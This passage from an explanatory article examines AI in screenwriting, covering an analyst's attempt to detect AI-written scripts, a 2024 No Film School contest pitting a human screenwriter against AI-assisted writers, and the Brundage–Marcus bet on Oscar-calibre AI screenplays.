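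He then asked a chatbot to look for AI writing in the scripts. It gave different answers when he repeated the test, and it flagged *Free Guy* as possibly AI-written, though that script predates such models. His own sample of AI screenwriting was much easier to spot. It described a detective's office as "a coffin of shadows" and used a metaphor or simile in nearly every sentence. His researcher, who had read scripts for a studio for over ten years, rated AI scripts as better than beginners' but worse than professionals'.

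The word count is fair evidence that few of these writers were pasting in raw AI text. The analyst acknowledges that it can't detect a writer who used AI for the outline or who thoroughly rewrote the AI's pages. Some of the scripts may have been years old when they made the list. He took most of the 41 words from research on academic papers and short stories, and models may have different habits in screenplays. Chakrabarty and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning removes many of the signs of AI writing.

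The scripts he tested go no further than 2024, so his result doesn't cover the "GPT-5 pass", which began the following year. In February 2026, he announced in a newsletter, *Gavin Newsom Quietly Betrayed California's Journalists*, that he could not update the analysis.

### Ten pages each

The closest thing to a public contest between a screenwriter and AI took place in 2024 on the website No Film School. Jason Hellerman, the site's resident screenwriter, competed against Matt Allen and Krista Suh, who use AI in their writing. Google's Gemini supplied the premise, in which a burnt-out bodyguard and a pop star witness a murder, and each side wrote ten pages. The public voted without knowing which side had written which pages.

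Hellerman reports three polls of about 500 votes each in *The Results of the NFS AI vs. Human Screenwriting Challenge*. Voters chose his script as the better screenplay, but more of them thought his was the one written by AI. They split about evenly on which script they wanted to keep reading. Prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain Hellerman's win, because voters who disliked AI and thought they had spotted its script would mostly have voted against his.

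The polls were on X, where No Film School had a problem with bots. The staff had to delete or block accounts with no posts and no followers, and nobody knows whether those accounts voted. Hellerman did not think they changed the outcome, but a few dozen votes either way would have given the evenly split poll a clear winner.

Allen and Suh prompted ChatGPT and Claude 3.5, both now far behind current models, and then rewrote the output. The public was therefore comparing pages by one professional working alone to pages by two professionals working from an AI draft. The close result shows that an AI draft did not stop good writers from producing competitive pages, but it doesn't show how much the draft helped them.

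Allen thought that speed settled the matter and that producers would choose it, "especially for the first draft." Hellerman, who had spent three hours and 24 minutes on his ten pages, replied that nobody in Hollywood asks for ten pages in a hurry. He said that a writer on a commissioned feature typically gets three months and that executives want a script that is ready to shoot. Entertainment Strategy Guy agreed, because removing the metaphors from his AI sample looked like more work than writing the scene himself. This argument depends on how bad the first draft is. It was a good argument against the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as AI drafts improve.

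### A bet on Oscar-calibre screenplays

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, publicly bet Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, that AI would be able to do most of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks is to write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement.

The bet has a year left. The Academy now accepts only scripts by human authors, so an Oscar nomination can't decide the screenplay question. People would have to read an AI's script and compare it with the nominees. On the published evidence, Marcus is ahead on this task. In July 2026, AI was still losing to professionals at a length of two pages, even with a human's plot to work from. But the model in that test is no longer among the best, and the one professional screenwriter on the panel already preferred its scripts.
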